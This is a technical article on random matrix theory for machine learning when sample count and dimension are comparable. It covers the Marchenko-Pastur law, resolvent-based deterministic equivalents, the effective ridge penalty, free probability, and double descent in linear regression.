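# Random matrix theory and machine learning when sample count and dimension are comparable

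## What is the proportional regime, and why do classical approximations fail there?

Random matrix theory is the branch of probability that studies large matrices with random entries, especially their eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Such matrices are common in machine learning. For example, a training set of n examples, each a list of d numbers, is an n-by-d matrix of random entries. When n is far larger than d, classical statistical approximations describe well what a model learns from this matrix. In the proportional regime, where n and d are of similar size, those approximations fail, and random matrix theory provides formulas to replace them.

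In supervised learning, a learner receives n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Each input x is a vector of d numbers, each target y is a number or a class label, and the pairs come independently from one unknown distribution. The learner uses these examples to find a rule that predicts y for new inputs from the same distribution. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, use this setup and consider rules that depend on the input only through a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·x. Most of the exact theory starts from these linear models.

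The population covariance Σ of mean-zero inputs x is the expected value of xxᵀ, a d-by-d matrix whose entry (i, j) measures how coordinates i and j vary together. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions in the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. We cannot observe Σ, but we can compute the sample covariance, Σ̂ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n, which averages xxᵀ over the n training inputs instead of over the distribution.

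"Gaussian data" means that the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Each input can be written as x = Σ^(1/2) z, where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The assumption does not restrict how y depends on the inputs. Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, calls it "generally at best approximately true".

### Three ways to let the data grow

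Exact error formulas for a given n and d are seldom usable, so theorists take a limit and hope it approximates the real problem. The predicted error depends heavily on which limit they take.

Classical analysis keeps the dimension d fixed and sends the sample count n to infinity. The sample covariance Σ̂ then converges to the population covariance Σ by the law of large numbers, and most textbook statistics relies on this convergence. The proportional regime sends n and d to infinity together, with the ratio γ = d/n tending to a fixed positive number.

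The third option lets n grow as a power of d, say d² or d³. Here γ tends to zero, and the sample covariance of the raw inputs approaches Σ again. Some results from the proportional regime still hold. El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, proved that for Gaussian inputs the largest sample eigenvalue follows the same limit law, with the same centring and scaling, when n/d tends to infinity. The larger sample is useful because a model can learn rather little when n is only proportional to d. Pedregosa, Paquette and colleagues explain in *Random Matrix Theory for Machine Learning* that this many examples are just enough to tell linear combinations of the coordinates apart, so a model can learn only the linear part of its target and the rest acts as noise. A quadratic function of d coordinates has about d²/2 coefficients, which is why polynomial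 scaling is used with kernels and random features.

The classical and proportional limits differ in how much data is available per unknown. Couillet and Debbah (2011), in *Signal Processing in Large Systems*, point out that the training inputs contain nd numbers, while Σ has d² entries to estimate, giving a ratio of n/d. This ratio grows without bound as n increases with d fixed. In the proportional regime, it stays at 1/γ however large the dataset becomes, because the number of entries to estimate grows as fast as the number of data values.

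### Why the entries converge and the matrix does not

In the simplest case, Σ is the identity matrix I. Each entry of Σ̂ is then an average of n independent products with mean 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its error is therefore of order 1/√n, which vanishes in both the classical and proportional regimes. Couillet and Liao note in *Random Matrix Methods for Machine Learning* that even the largest error among all d² entries tends to zero, provided d grows no faster than some power of n, so Σ̂ looks like the identity when inspected entry by entry.

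Now let d = 2n, an example that Couillet and Debbah work through. Each entry of Σ̂ still converges to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. But Σ̂ is a sum of n rank-one matrices, so its rank is at most n, and at least half of its d eigenvalues are exactly 0.

The paradox comes from using entrywise convergence for a matrix that keeps growing. A better measure of size is the operator norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. For a symmetric d × d matrix, it is at least as large as the biggest entry in absolute value and can be up to d times larger. If d stays fixed, the norm therefore goes to zero whenever the biggest entry does, but if d grows, many small errors can add up and keep the norm from going to zero.

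For Gaussian inputs with Σ = I, the off-diagonal entries of Σ̂ have variance 1/n and the diagonal entries have variance 2/n, so the expected sum of squared errors over the whole matrix is d(d + 1)/n. Because Σ̂ − I is symmetric, this sum equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which are the squared distances between the sample eigenvalues and their true value of 1. Dividing by d gives a mean squared distance of (d + 1)/n, which is approximately γ. This error does not shrink as n and d grow in proportion, even when γ < 1 and Σ̂ has full rank and no obvious defect.

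The operator norm is also the relevant measure for learning, and Couillet and Liao give two reasons. It is induced by Euclidean length, which is used to measure errors in a weight vector, and two matrices that are close in operator norm must have nearly equal eigenvalues. Matrices whose entries are close may still have very different eigenvalues or produce large errors in the weight vector.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

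The sample eigenvalues do not settle at 1, but they do settle. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that when Σ = I and d/n tends to γ, the histogram of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ tends to a fixed curve. Its density is

f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πγx), for x between x₋ and x₊,

with edges

x₋ = (1 − √γ)² and x₊ = (1 + √γ)².

When γ exceeds 1, the law also places a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues at zero, corresponding to directions in which the training inputs do not vary. Couillet and Liao note that the law holds when the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, even if they are not Gaussian. For a general Σ, the histogram still converges, as Dobriban and Wager recount, but finding the limit requires solving an equation that usually has no closed-form solution.

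Consider n = 1000 examples in d = 500 dimensions with identity covariance, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. Here γ = 0.5 and √γ ≈ 0.707, which puts the edges at about 0.086 and 2.91. A typical off-diagonal entry of Σ̂ is wrong by only 0.03, yet the largest sample eigenvalue is about 34 times the smallest. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by their variance, would find strong and weak directions in these data, but the differences between them would be entirely an artefact of the sample size. Johnstone gives a more extreme example with n = d = 10, where a typical sample has eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07, and warns that one might be tempted to read real structure into them.

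Adding data narrows the spread of the eigenvalues slowly. The distance between the edges is 4√γ, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Couillet and Liao suggest, as a rule of thumb, that classical approximations need n to be at least 100 times d, and even at that ratio the eigenvalues range from 0.81 to 1.21. Many familiar datasets fall short of this. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has about 6000 training images of each digit in 784 dimensions, or fewer than eight examples per dimension. Couillet and Liao call estimating a covariance matrix for each digit "likely a hazardous undertaking".

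### What inversion does to the error

Many methods invert Σ̂, and its small eigenvalues then cause most of the error. Suppose y = w*·x + ε, where w* is the true weight vector and ε is independent noise with variance σ². The least-squares estimate w minimises the average squared error on the training set. For n > d, its error w − w* equals Σ̂⁻¹ times the average of xᵢεᵢ.

Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue ℓ, the average has variance σ²ℓ/n. Inversion divides the average by ℓ, and so its variance by ℓ², which gives the error a variance of σ²/(nℓ). Where ℓ is small, the training inputs hardly vary, so they carry little information about the weight, and noise determines its estimated value. In the example above, the direction with ℓ = 0.086 has about twelve times the variance that the true eigenvalue would give, and the direction with ℓ = 2.91 has about a third of it. Although the sample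 eigenvalues average 1, their inverses average 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, so the increases outweigh the decreases.

A new input varies fully in every direction, including those the training set barely covered. Summing the variances over all d directions gives an excess test error of σ²γ/(1 − γ), whereas the classical approximation gives σ²γ. Excess test error is the expected squared error on new data, leaving out the noise that no predictor can remove. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, compare the two regimes and find that the classical formula remains correct if the error is measured at the training inputs. There the poorly estimated weights multiply coordinates that barely vary, so a check on the training inputs would not reveal the problem.

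| γ = d/n | Range of sample eigenvalues | Mean inverse eigenvalue | Excess test error, classical | Excess test error, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.01 | 0.010 σ² | 0.0101 σ² |
| 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 1.11 | 0.10 σ² | 0.11 σ² |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 1.33 | 0.25 σ² | 0.33 σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.086 to 2.91 | 2 | 0.50 σ² | 1.0 σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 10 | 0.90 σ² | 9.0 σ² |

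The proportional formula diverges at γ = 1. This divergence is the peak of double descent, in which test error rises until the model can just fit its training data, then falls.

### Why a limit helps with finite data

Theorems about infinite matrices are relevant to a problem with n = 1000 for two reasons. The proportional limit keeps γ, the ratio of dimension to sample count, at its value in the real problem, whereas the classical limit sets it to zero. The quantities of interest are also averages over hundreds of eigenvalues, and such averages vary little from one training set to the next.

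The mean inverse eigenvalue is a convenient test of the proportional limit because, for Gaussian data with identity covariance, its expected value has an exact formula at every size, n/(n − d − 1). With n = 1000 and d = 500, the exact value is 2.004 and the limit is 2. With n = 20 and d = 10, the exact value is 2.22, still far closer to 2 than to the classical value of 1. The approximation is worse near γ = 1. With n = 1000 and d = 990, the exact value is 111 and the limit is 100.

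Couillet and Debbah simulated a single random sample covariance matrix with n = 2000 and d = 500. The histogram of its eigenvalues closely follows the Marchenko-Pastur curve, and no eigenvalue appears to fall outside the predicted edges of 0.25 and 2.25. Limits for individual eigenvalues can be accurate at much smaller sizes. In a related problem with two sample covariance matrices, Johnstone compared the limiting distribution of the largest eigenvalue with exact tables and judged it "quite good" with only five variables. These results don't guarantee accuracy in other cases, since a limit theorem alone gives no bound on the error at a particular n.

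### From Wishart to overparametrised networks

In 1928 John Wishart derived the exact distribution of the sample covariance matrix for Gaussian data, up to a factor of n. According to Johnstone, five statisticians on three continents found the joint distribution of its eigenvalues at about the same time in 1939. The exact formulas were unwieldy, and statisticians rarely had many variables, so they approximated the formulas by holding d fixed as n grew. By contrast, from the 1950s Eugene Wigner and other physicists modelled the energy levels of heavy nuclei as eigenvalues of random matrices, and the natural limit was to let the matrix size grow. Marchenko and Pastur's theorem also lets the matrix size grow, but for covariance matrices.

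It was also used for prediction early on, mostly in Soviet work that few others followed. Dobriban and Wager credit results on classification to Andrey Kolmogorov and to Šarūnas Raudys, who published in 1967, and they call Vadim Serdobolskii's 1983 analysis of a regularised classifier "remarkably early".

Around 1990, physicists including Elizabeth Gardner, Haim Sompolinsky and Manfred Opper treated simple neural networks as physical systems with many interacting parts. They calculated how well the networks learn when the numbers of examples and weights grow in proportion. Their main tool was the replica method, a technique from the theory of disordered magnets. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the method as powerful but non-rigorous. Mathematicians have proved many of its predictions by other means.

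A practical observation about neural networks prompted the revival after 2018. Networks with more parameters than training examples could memorise pure noise, yet they predicted well on real data, contrary to the standard account of overfitting. Pedregosa and colleagues trace the response from Mikhail Belkin's work on kernel methods, which showed the same behaviour in much simpler models, to exact calculations in 2019. Trevor Hastie and colleagues treated linear regression, and Song Mei and Andrea Montanari treated networks with a random first layer. Papers on quite different models now routinely use the Marchenko-Pastur theorem. One example is *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the family of models behind many image generators.

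Maleki and colleagues find the regime appealing because it lets theory predict errors down to the constant, whereas older theory gave only rates, and because these predictions agree very well with performance in practice. They list extending the theory beyond Gaussian inputs as one of the field's open directions.

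## How do random matrix methods replace a random training set with a deterministic formula?

In the proportional regime, the sample covariance Σ̂ stays far from Σ however large the dataset, but single numbers computed from Σ̂ usually become nearly deterministic. Liao and Mahoney illustrate this with a vector of d independent entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared distance between the vector and its mean is d, which grows with the dimension, but the average of the entries lies within about 1/√d of zero. A model's test error is also a single number computed from many random entries, so a fixed formula can predict it even though no fixed matrix is close to Σ̂.

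### Ridge regression errors as functions of the resolvent

Ridge regression chooses the weights w that minimise the mean squared training error plus λ‖w‖², where λ is a penalty on large weights. Stack the training inputs as the rows of an n-by-d matrix X and the targets in a vector y. The minimiser is then

ŵ = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy/n.

The matrix R = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ is the resolvent of Σ̂. It has the same eigenvectors as Σ̂, and where Σ̂ has an eigenvalue ℓ, R has 1/(ℓ + λ). Suppose y = Xw* + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². Substituting this into the formula for ŵ gives

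w* − ŵ = λRw* − RXᵀε/n.

The first term is the shrinkage that the penalty causes, and the second is the noise that the model has fitted. Averaged over the noise, the excess test error is

λ² w*ᵀRΣRw* + (σ²/n) tr[ΣΣ̂R²],

where tr denotes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Stark and Dörnemann (2026), in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, start their analysis of ridge regression from this decomposition. All of its randomness comes from Σ̂. The shrinkage part is a bilinear form, meaning a matrix with a fixed vector on either side, and the noise part is a trace. Because Σ̂R² is the derivative of λR with respect to λ, the noise part requires only tr[ΣR] as a function of λ.

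The average eigenvalue of the resolvent, m = (1/d) tr R, is the Stieltjes transform of the sample eigenvalues. As a function of λ, it determines their whole distribution. Evaluating m at λ = −x − iη, for a tiny positive η, and dividing its imaginary part by π gives the density at x. Test error also depends on the eigenvectors, which can be recovered from the full resolvent but not from m.

### Deterministic equivalents

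A deterministic equivalent of R is a non-random matrix R̄ for which (1/n) tr[AR] − (1/n) tr[AR̄] and aᵀRb − aᵀR̄b both tend to zero. Here A is any matrix of bounded operator norm, a and b are any vectors of bounded length, and none of the three depends on the training inputs.

When Σ = I, γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues of R range from 0.33 to 5.4 at any large matrix size, while R̄ is 1.483 times the identity, so the two matrices are far apart in operator norm. But for a unit vector a chosen in advance, aᵀRa is close to 1.483, because it is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues of R in which none is systematically weighted more than another. If a is instead the eigenvector of Σ̂ with the smallest eigenvalue, aᵀRa is 5.4, and the deterministic equivalent R̄ gives the wrong answer because a depends on the data. The classical approximation, which replaces Σ̂ with Σ, gives 0.91 for every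 unit vector a.

### Removing one sample

This derivation of R̄ follows a short one by Liao and Mahoney, which they call heuristic because it omits the probability bounds. By the definition of the resolvent, RΣ̂ + λR = I, where RΣ̂ is the average of Rxᵢxᵢᵀ over the n training inputs. This average is hard to evaluate because R depends on xᵢ.

To separate them, let R₋ᵢ be the resolvent with the ith term deleted from the sum that defines Σ̂. The Sherman-Morrison identity, which describes how an inverse changes when a rank-one matrix is added, gives

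Rxᵢ = R₋ᵢxᵢ / (1 + qᵢ), where qᵢ = xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ/n.

So far everything is exact.

R₋ᵢ depends only on the other n − 1 inputs, so it is independent of xᵢ, and the mean of qᵢ given those inputs is tr[ΣR₋ᵢ]/n. For Gaussian inputs, the conditional variance of qᵢ is 2 tr[(ΣR₋ᵢ)²]/n². The trace in this variance is a sum of d bounded terms, and d is comparable to n, so the variance is of order 1/n and qᵢ stays near its mean. The Hanson-Wright inequality gives a similar bound on the deviation of qᵢ from its mean for non-Gaussian inputs with independent, light-tailed coordinates. Deleting one input changes tr[ΣR]/n only by order 1/n, and tr[ΣR]/n varies little between training sets. All the qᵢ are therefore close to one non-random number, δ.

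With 1 + δ in every denominator, take expectations. Independence gives E[R₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ] = E[R₋ᵢ]Σ, which is close to E[R]Σ. The original identity becomes E[R]Σ/(1 + δ) + λE[R] ≈ I, so the equivalent is

R̄ = (Σ/(1 + δ) + λI)⁻¹.

It remains to find δ, which must equal tr[ΣR̄]/n. Since R̄ contains δ, this is an equation for δ in terms of itself, known as a fixed-point equation. Writing κ = λ(1 + δ) puts it in its usual form:

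κ = λ + (κ/n) tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹], with R̄ = (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹.

The equation depends only on λ, n and the eigenvalues of Σ, not on the training inputs. It has exactly one positive solution, because dividing both sides by κ makes the left side 1 and the right side a function that falls steadily from infinity to zero as κ grows.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) also uses leave-one-out resolvents to prove a deterministic equivalent.

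### A gap in a standard proof

A full proof must control the random matrix R as well as its expectation, and independence alone is not enough to do this. For a bilinear form, the average contribution over all n samples concentrates around its mean, although the contribution of a single sample, aᵀR₋ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀb, does not. Proving that the average concentrates requires a separate argument.

Many papers took this argument from a lemma that Francisco Rubio and Xavier Mestre published in 2011. According to the lemma, if each matrix C₋ⱼ depends only on the samples other than xⱼ, then the average of the quadratic forms xⱼᵀC₋ⱼxⱼ, minus their means, tends to zero. Stark and Dörnemann found a counterexample with two-dimensional inputs whose coordinates are independent fair signs, +1 or −1. They set the diagonal entries of C₋ⱼ to zero and each off-diagonal entry to half the product of all the signs in the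 other samples. Each quadratic form then equals the product of every sign in the dataset, so all n forms are equal and their average is +1 or −1 for every n.

Stark and Dörnemann repair the step for sample covariance matrices. In the counterexample, changing one other sample can flip the sign of C₋ⱼ. A second use of the Sherman-Morrison identity shows that such a change barely affects a leave-one-out resolvent, so the terms are nearly uncorrelated and average out. Papers on distributed regression and cross-validation had used or adapted the lemma. Stark and Dörnemann conclude that the averaging step in those papers needs further justification, but not that the results are false.

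### What κ measures

If the labels contain no noise, the trained weights are ŵ = (I − λR)w*, and replacing R by R̄ gives Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹w*. Ridge regression with penalty κ and unlimited data would return these same weights. On average, then, training on a finite sample with penalty λ shrinks the weights as if the sample were infinite and the penalty were κ. The extra penalty due to finite sampling, κ − λ, is never negative and vanishes when n is much larger than d.

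Along a population eigenvector with eigenvalue s, training recovers on average a fraction s/(s + κ) of the true weight. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) therefore also describes κ as a threshold. The model learns directions whose variance is well above κ and mostly misses those well below it.

The sum of these fractions, D = tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹], acts as an effective number of dimensions. The fixed-point equation then becomes κ = λ/(1 − D/n), so the extra penalty grows as D approaches n. If Σ is invertible and d exceeds n, then as λ goes to zero, κ approaches the positive value at which D = n. Minimum-norm regression, the λ → 0 limit of ridge, therefore has an effective penalty even without an explicit one.

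The ratio κ/λ also links training error to test error. By the Sherman-Morrison identity again, the model's residual on training example i equals the residual it would have had without training on that example, divided by 1 + qᵢ. Every 1 + qᵢ is close to κ/λ, which gives

training error ≈ (λ/κ)² × (excess test error + σ²).

Atanasov and colleagues derive the same relation by another method. The relation is useful because the training inputs alone are enough to estimate κ, as the reciprocal of (1/n) tr[(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹]. Multiplying the training error by the estimated (κ/λ)² gives generalised cross-validation, a classical estimate of test error that requires no held-out data or knowledge of Σ.

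### The identity case

When Σ = I, the fixed-point equation is κ = λ + γκ/(1 + κ), a quadratic with positive root

κ = ½ [λ + γ − 1 + √((λ + γ − 1)² + 4λ)].

Atanasov and colleagues print 4γλ as the last term under the root, a misprint, since the result does not solve their own equation.

For γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the square root is √0.56 ≈ 0.748 and κ ≈ 0.174. Repeated substitution into the right-hand side, starting from κ = 0.1, gives 0.145, 0.163 and 0.170, and converges to the same value. The finite sample raises the penalty by about three quarters, and test error including label noise is (κ/λ)² ≈ 3 times the training error.

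| γ = d/n | κ when λ → 0 | κ when λ = 0.1 | κ when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.110 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.174 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.370 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.18 | 2.41 |

As λ goes to zero, κ tends to zero for γ below 1 and to γ − 1 for γ above 1. With twice as many dimensions as examples, minimum-norm regression therefore has κ = 1 and recovers on average half of each true weight. Geometry gives the same fraction, because without noise the minimum-norm solution is the projection of w* onto the span of the training inputs, and projecting a fixed vector onto the span of n random directions in d dimensions gives, on average, n/d times that vector.

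The Marchenko-Pastur law follows from the same equation. With Σ = I, R̄ is m times the identity and δ = γm, so the formula for R̄ reduces to

1/m = λ + 1/(1 + γm), or γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m − 1 = 0.

When λ = −x for a positive x, the discriminant of the quadratic is (x − x₋)(x − x₊), where x₋ and x₊ are the law's edges, (1 ± √γ)². The discriminant is negative between the edges, so m is complex there, and the imaginary part of m divided by π is the Marchenko-Pastur density.

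### From κ to test error

The noise part of the test error now takes one line. It is σ² times the derivative of λ tr[ΣR]/n with respect to λ. The deterministic equivalent of λ tr[ΣR]/n is (κ/n) tr[Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹], which the fixed-point equation sets equal to κ − λ. Noise therefore contributes

σ² (dκ/dλ − 1).

Two functions can be close while their derivatives differ, so differentiating an approximation needs justification. Stark and Dörnemann prove that the derivatives of the resolvent converge at the same rate as the resolvent. For Σ = I and γ < 1, κ is close to λ/(1 − γ) when λ is small, and the formula gives σ²γ/(1 − γ) for least squares. At γ = 1, κ behaves like √λ, and its infinite slope at λ = 0 produces the peak in test error.

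The shrinkage part contains R twice, in the product RΣR. Replacing each R by R̄ gives the wrong answer, because both copies come from the same random sample and their errors don't average out separately. Atanasov and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a small multiple JΣ to Σ̂. The derivative of (Σ̂ + JΣ + λI)⁻¹ with respect to J, at J = 0, is −RΣR, so an equivalent for this single inverse gives one for the product:

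RΣR ≈ R̄ΣR̄ / (1 − tr[Σ²(Σ + κI)⁻²]/n).

In the running example, squaring R̄ gives 2.20 for the average of 1/(ℓ + λ)², and dividing by the denominator, 0.637, gives the correct value of 3.45. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives the corresponding formula with any fixed bounded matrix between the two resolvents. Stark and Dörnemann allow the two resolvents to have different penalties.

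### Free probability

The leave-one-out argument must be adapted whenever the model changes, for example when a random layer processes the inputs before the regression. Free probability, a theory of random variables that do not commute, provides rules for combining random matrices whose separate behaviour is known.

For Gaussian data, Σ̂ = Σ^(1/2) W Σ^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance of n inputs with identity covariance. Sampling thus multiplies the population covariance Σ by noise. The eigenvalues of a product of two matrices generally depend on both the eigenvalues of the two matrices and how their eigenvectors line up. In the limit of large matrices, the eigenvalues of the two matrices are enough if the matrices are free, which roughly means that the eigenvectors of one are randomly rotated relative to those of the other.

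The rule for products uses the S-transform. For a matrix A with positive eigenvalues, let u = (1/d) tr[A(A + λI)⁻¹], which falls from 1 to 0 as λ grows. The S-transform at u is

S_A(u) = (1 − u)/(λu),

where λ is the penalty that produces this u. (Most authors write the argument as −u.) The identity matrix has S = 1 everywhere. If A and B are free, the S-transform of their product is S_A(u) S_B(u).

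Applying the rule to Σ̂ gives S_Σ̂(u) = S_Σ(u) S_W(u). Let κ be the penalty that gives Σ the same u as Σ̂ has at penalty λ. The definition then gives S_Σ̂(u)/S_Σ(u) = κ/λ, so S_W(u) is the factor by which sampling raises the penalty. Atanasov and colleagues show that S_W(u) = 1/(1 − γu), so κ = λ/(1 − γu), which is the fixed-point equation again.

Other kinds of noise require only additional factors. A chain of random Gaussian layers contributes one factor of similar form per layer. For a two-layer product with dimensions 200, 1000 and 6000, the resulting curve closely matches the simulated eigenvalues. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) handles training examples that depend on one another, such as successive measurements, by including an S-transform of the correlations between samples. The method requires freeness, so if the noise favours particular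 eigenvectors of Σ, multiplying the S-transforms no longer gives the right eigenvalues.

### Automating the algebra with auto-fpt

Expressions with several random matrices and nested inverses can take pages of algebra even with these rules. Subramonian and Dohmatob (2025) introduce *auto-fpt*, a Python tool that derives the fixed-point equations symbolically.

Its input is a linear pencil, a larger block matrix in which the random matrices appear only linearly and whose inverse contains the wanted expression as one block. For example, (ZᵀZ + I)⁻¹ is the lower-right block of the inverse of

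[ I  −Z ]
[ Zᵀ  I ].

The tool separates the random blocks from the fixed ones and represents each distinct matrix by a scalar to speed up the algebra. It then makes the block matrix symmetric and applies the R-transform, the S-transform's counterpart for sums, to get equations for the average traces of the blocks. It collects equations until every unknown has one, then removes duplicates. For the pencil above, it returns two equations, and eliminating one unknown gives the Marchenko-Pastur equation.

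Subramonian and Dohmatob also recover both the equation for κ and the known error formula for ridge regression, as well as a pair of polynomial equations for a random features model, a network that trains only its output layer. Another example uses a dataset that mixes two populations with different covariances, as happens when a model trains on both real and synthetic data. Each population has its own fixed-point equation, and the equations are coupled.

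The tool assumes that the random matrices are Gaussian with independent entries and that the fixed matrices commute. For instance, the second assumption excludes a target whose weight covariance has different eigenvectors from Σ. Users must still rewrite their problem as a trace, obtain the pencil from another program and solve the resulting equations. The paper contains no new theorems, but it reports that an early version of the tool guided derivations in two other studies.

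### How fast the approximation improves

Stark and Dörnemann give the most recent rates for a fixed range of positive penalties. The error of a bilinear form aᵀRb, with a and b of unit length, shrinks like 1/√n. For a normalised trace such as (1/d) tr R, which averages over all directions, it shrinks like 1/n. Ridge regression inherits both rates, and the formula for its excess test error is off by an amount of order

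‖w*‖²/√n + σ²/n.

Quadrupling the data therefore halves the bound on the shrinkage part and quarters the bound on the noise part. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, the sample eigenvectors point in uniformly random directions, so the spread of a bilinear form is easy to calculate. With n = 1000, d = 500 and λ = 0.1, aᵀRa has a standard deviation of about 0.07, or roughly 5% of its predicted value of 1.483.

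These rates require Σ to have bounded operator norm and the coordinates, before multiplication by Σ^(1/2), to be independent with bounded fourth moments. Neither γ nor the eigenvalues of Σ need to converge, so the formula can use the actual n, d and Σ of a problem. Earlier bounds by Hastie and colleagues required bounded moments of every order and γ bounded away from 1.

An error of order 1/√n can still be large for a particular dataset, because the constant is unspecified. With n = 1000, a constant of 1 gives an error of about 0.03, while a constant of 20 gives about 0.6. A finite-sample bound has to specify how the error depends on n, d and λ, and the probability that the bound holds. Chouard (2022), in *Quantitative deterministic equivalent of sample covariance matrices with a general dependence structure*, proves bounds that are explicit in the dimension and the penalty, and allows the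 coordinates of an input to depend on one another. In practice, theorists mostly check the formulas by simulation. Atanasov and colleagues simulated the case of identity covariance and λ = 0.001, averaging over 20 training sets, and found excellent agreement with the formulas for κ, the training error and the test error.

Small penalties are difficult because the proofs rely on the eigenvalues of R being at most 1/λ. This bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Minimum-norm regression then depends on the smallest non-zero sample eigenvalue staying away from zero, but this eigenvalue approaches zero near γ = 1.

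## What error does the theory predict for linear regression on Gaussian data?

For Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, the excess test error of minimum-norm regression tends to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

Here σ² is the noise variance, and r² = ‖w*‖² is the squared length of the true weight vector, which measures the strength of the signal. The error goes to infinity as γ approaches 1 from either side, so even linear regression shows double descent. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove that the formula holds whenever the data's coordinates are independent, standardised and have slightly more than four finite moments. A 1989 paper may have been the first to show the peak in minimum-norm regression, according to a historical note cited in *A U-turn on Double Descent*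 (2023).

### Where the two branches come from

Below the threshold, least squares has a unique solution, which would equal w* if the labels had no noise. All of the error therefore comes from fitting the noise, and its size follows from the mean inverse eigenvalue, 1/(1 − γ).

When d exceeds n, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training set exactly. The one with the smallest norm lies in the span of the training inputs. Let P be the projection onto that span. Substituting y = Xw* + ε gives

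ŵ − w* = −(I − P)w* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε.

The two terms are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the excess test error.

The first term, the bias, comes from the part of w* outside the span of the training inputs. The inputs span n random directions out of d, which account on average for a fraction n/d = 1/γ of the squared length of w*. The remainder is r²(1 − 1/γ), which grows with the dimension.

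The second term is the variance due to label noise, with expected squared length σ² tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]. Since X has independent standard normal entries, XXᵀ/d is also a sample covariance matrix, for d examples in n dimensions. The ratio of dimensions to examples is now 1/γ, so the mean inverse eigenvalue is 1/(1 − 1/γ). Multiplying by n/d gives tr[(XXᵀ)⁻¹] ≈ 1/(γ − 1).

The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so predicting zero for every input has an excess error of 1. The last two columns give the best ridge penalty and the resulting error.

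| γ = d/n | Bias | Variance | Minimum-norm error | Best λ | Error at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | diverges | diverges | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.275 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.85 |

Variance falls past the threshold even though the model still fits every noisy label exactly. When d is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so small weights are enough to fit the noise. Hastie and colleagues explain that with more columns in X, the solution can spread the same fit over more weights and make each one smaller. The squared norm of ŵ tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which in this example drops from 3.41 at γ = 1.1 to 0.26 at γ = 5.

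The larger model still predicts poorly here despite the second descent. The lowest error beyond the threshold is 0.75, at γ = 2, and as γ grows further the error returns to r², the error of predicting zero. In general, this local minimum is at γ = r/(r − σ) and exists only if r exceeds σ. With a weaker signal, minimum-norm regression is worse than predicting zero at every γ above 1.

The word "bias" has two meanings in this literature. The split above holds the training inputs fixed and averages only over the label noise. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, also averages over the inputs, which splits the bias r²(1 − 1/γ) into a smaller bias, r²(1 − 1/γ)², and a variance due to the random choice of inputs, r²(1/γ)(1 − 1/γ). The distinction matters when averaging several models, because Atanasov and colleagues show that averaging B models trained on separate datasets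 divides all the variance by B but does not change the smaller bias. At γ = 2 that bias is 0.25 and the total variance is 0.5, so averaging four models gives an error of 0.375. Training one model on all four datasets gives γ = 0.5 and a lower error of 0.25.

### The best ridge penalty

With identity covariance, the excess error of ridge regression is a sum over the sample eigenvalues ℓ, each of which contributes on average

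(λ²r²/d + σ²ℓ/n) / (ℓ + λ)².

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = σ²γ/r² for every ℓ, so the same penalty minimises every term, whatever the sample's eigenvalues. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) derive this for Gaussian data at every finite n and d in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*.

At the best penalty, each term shrinks to σ²/(n(ℓ + λ)), and the sum tends to r²κ/(1 + κ). For γ = 1 in the example, where the unregularised error diverges, the best penalty is λ = 0.25, which gives κ ≈ 0.640 and an error of 0.39. The penalty need not be exact. The error is 0.56 with λ = 0.05, a fifth of the best value, and 0.49 with λ = 1, but λ = 0.01 is too weak and leaves an error of 1.18.

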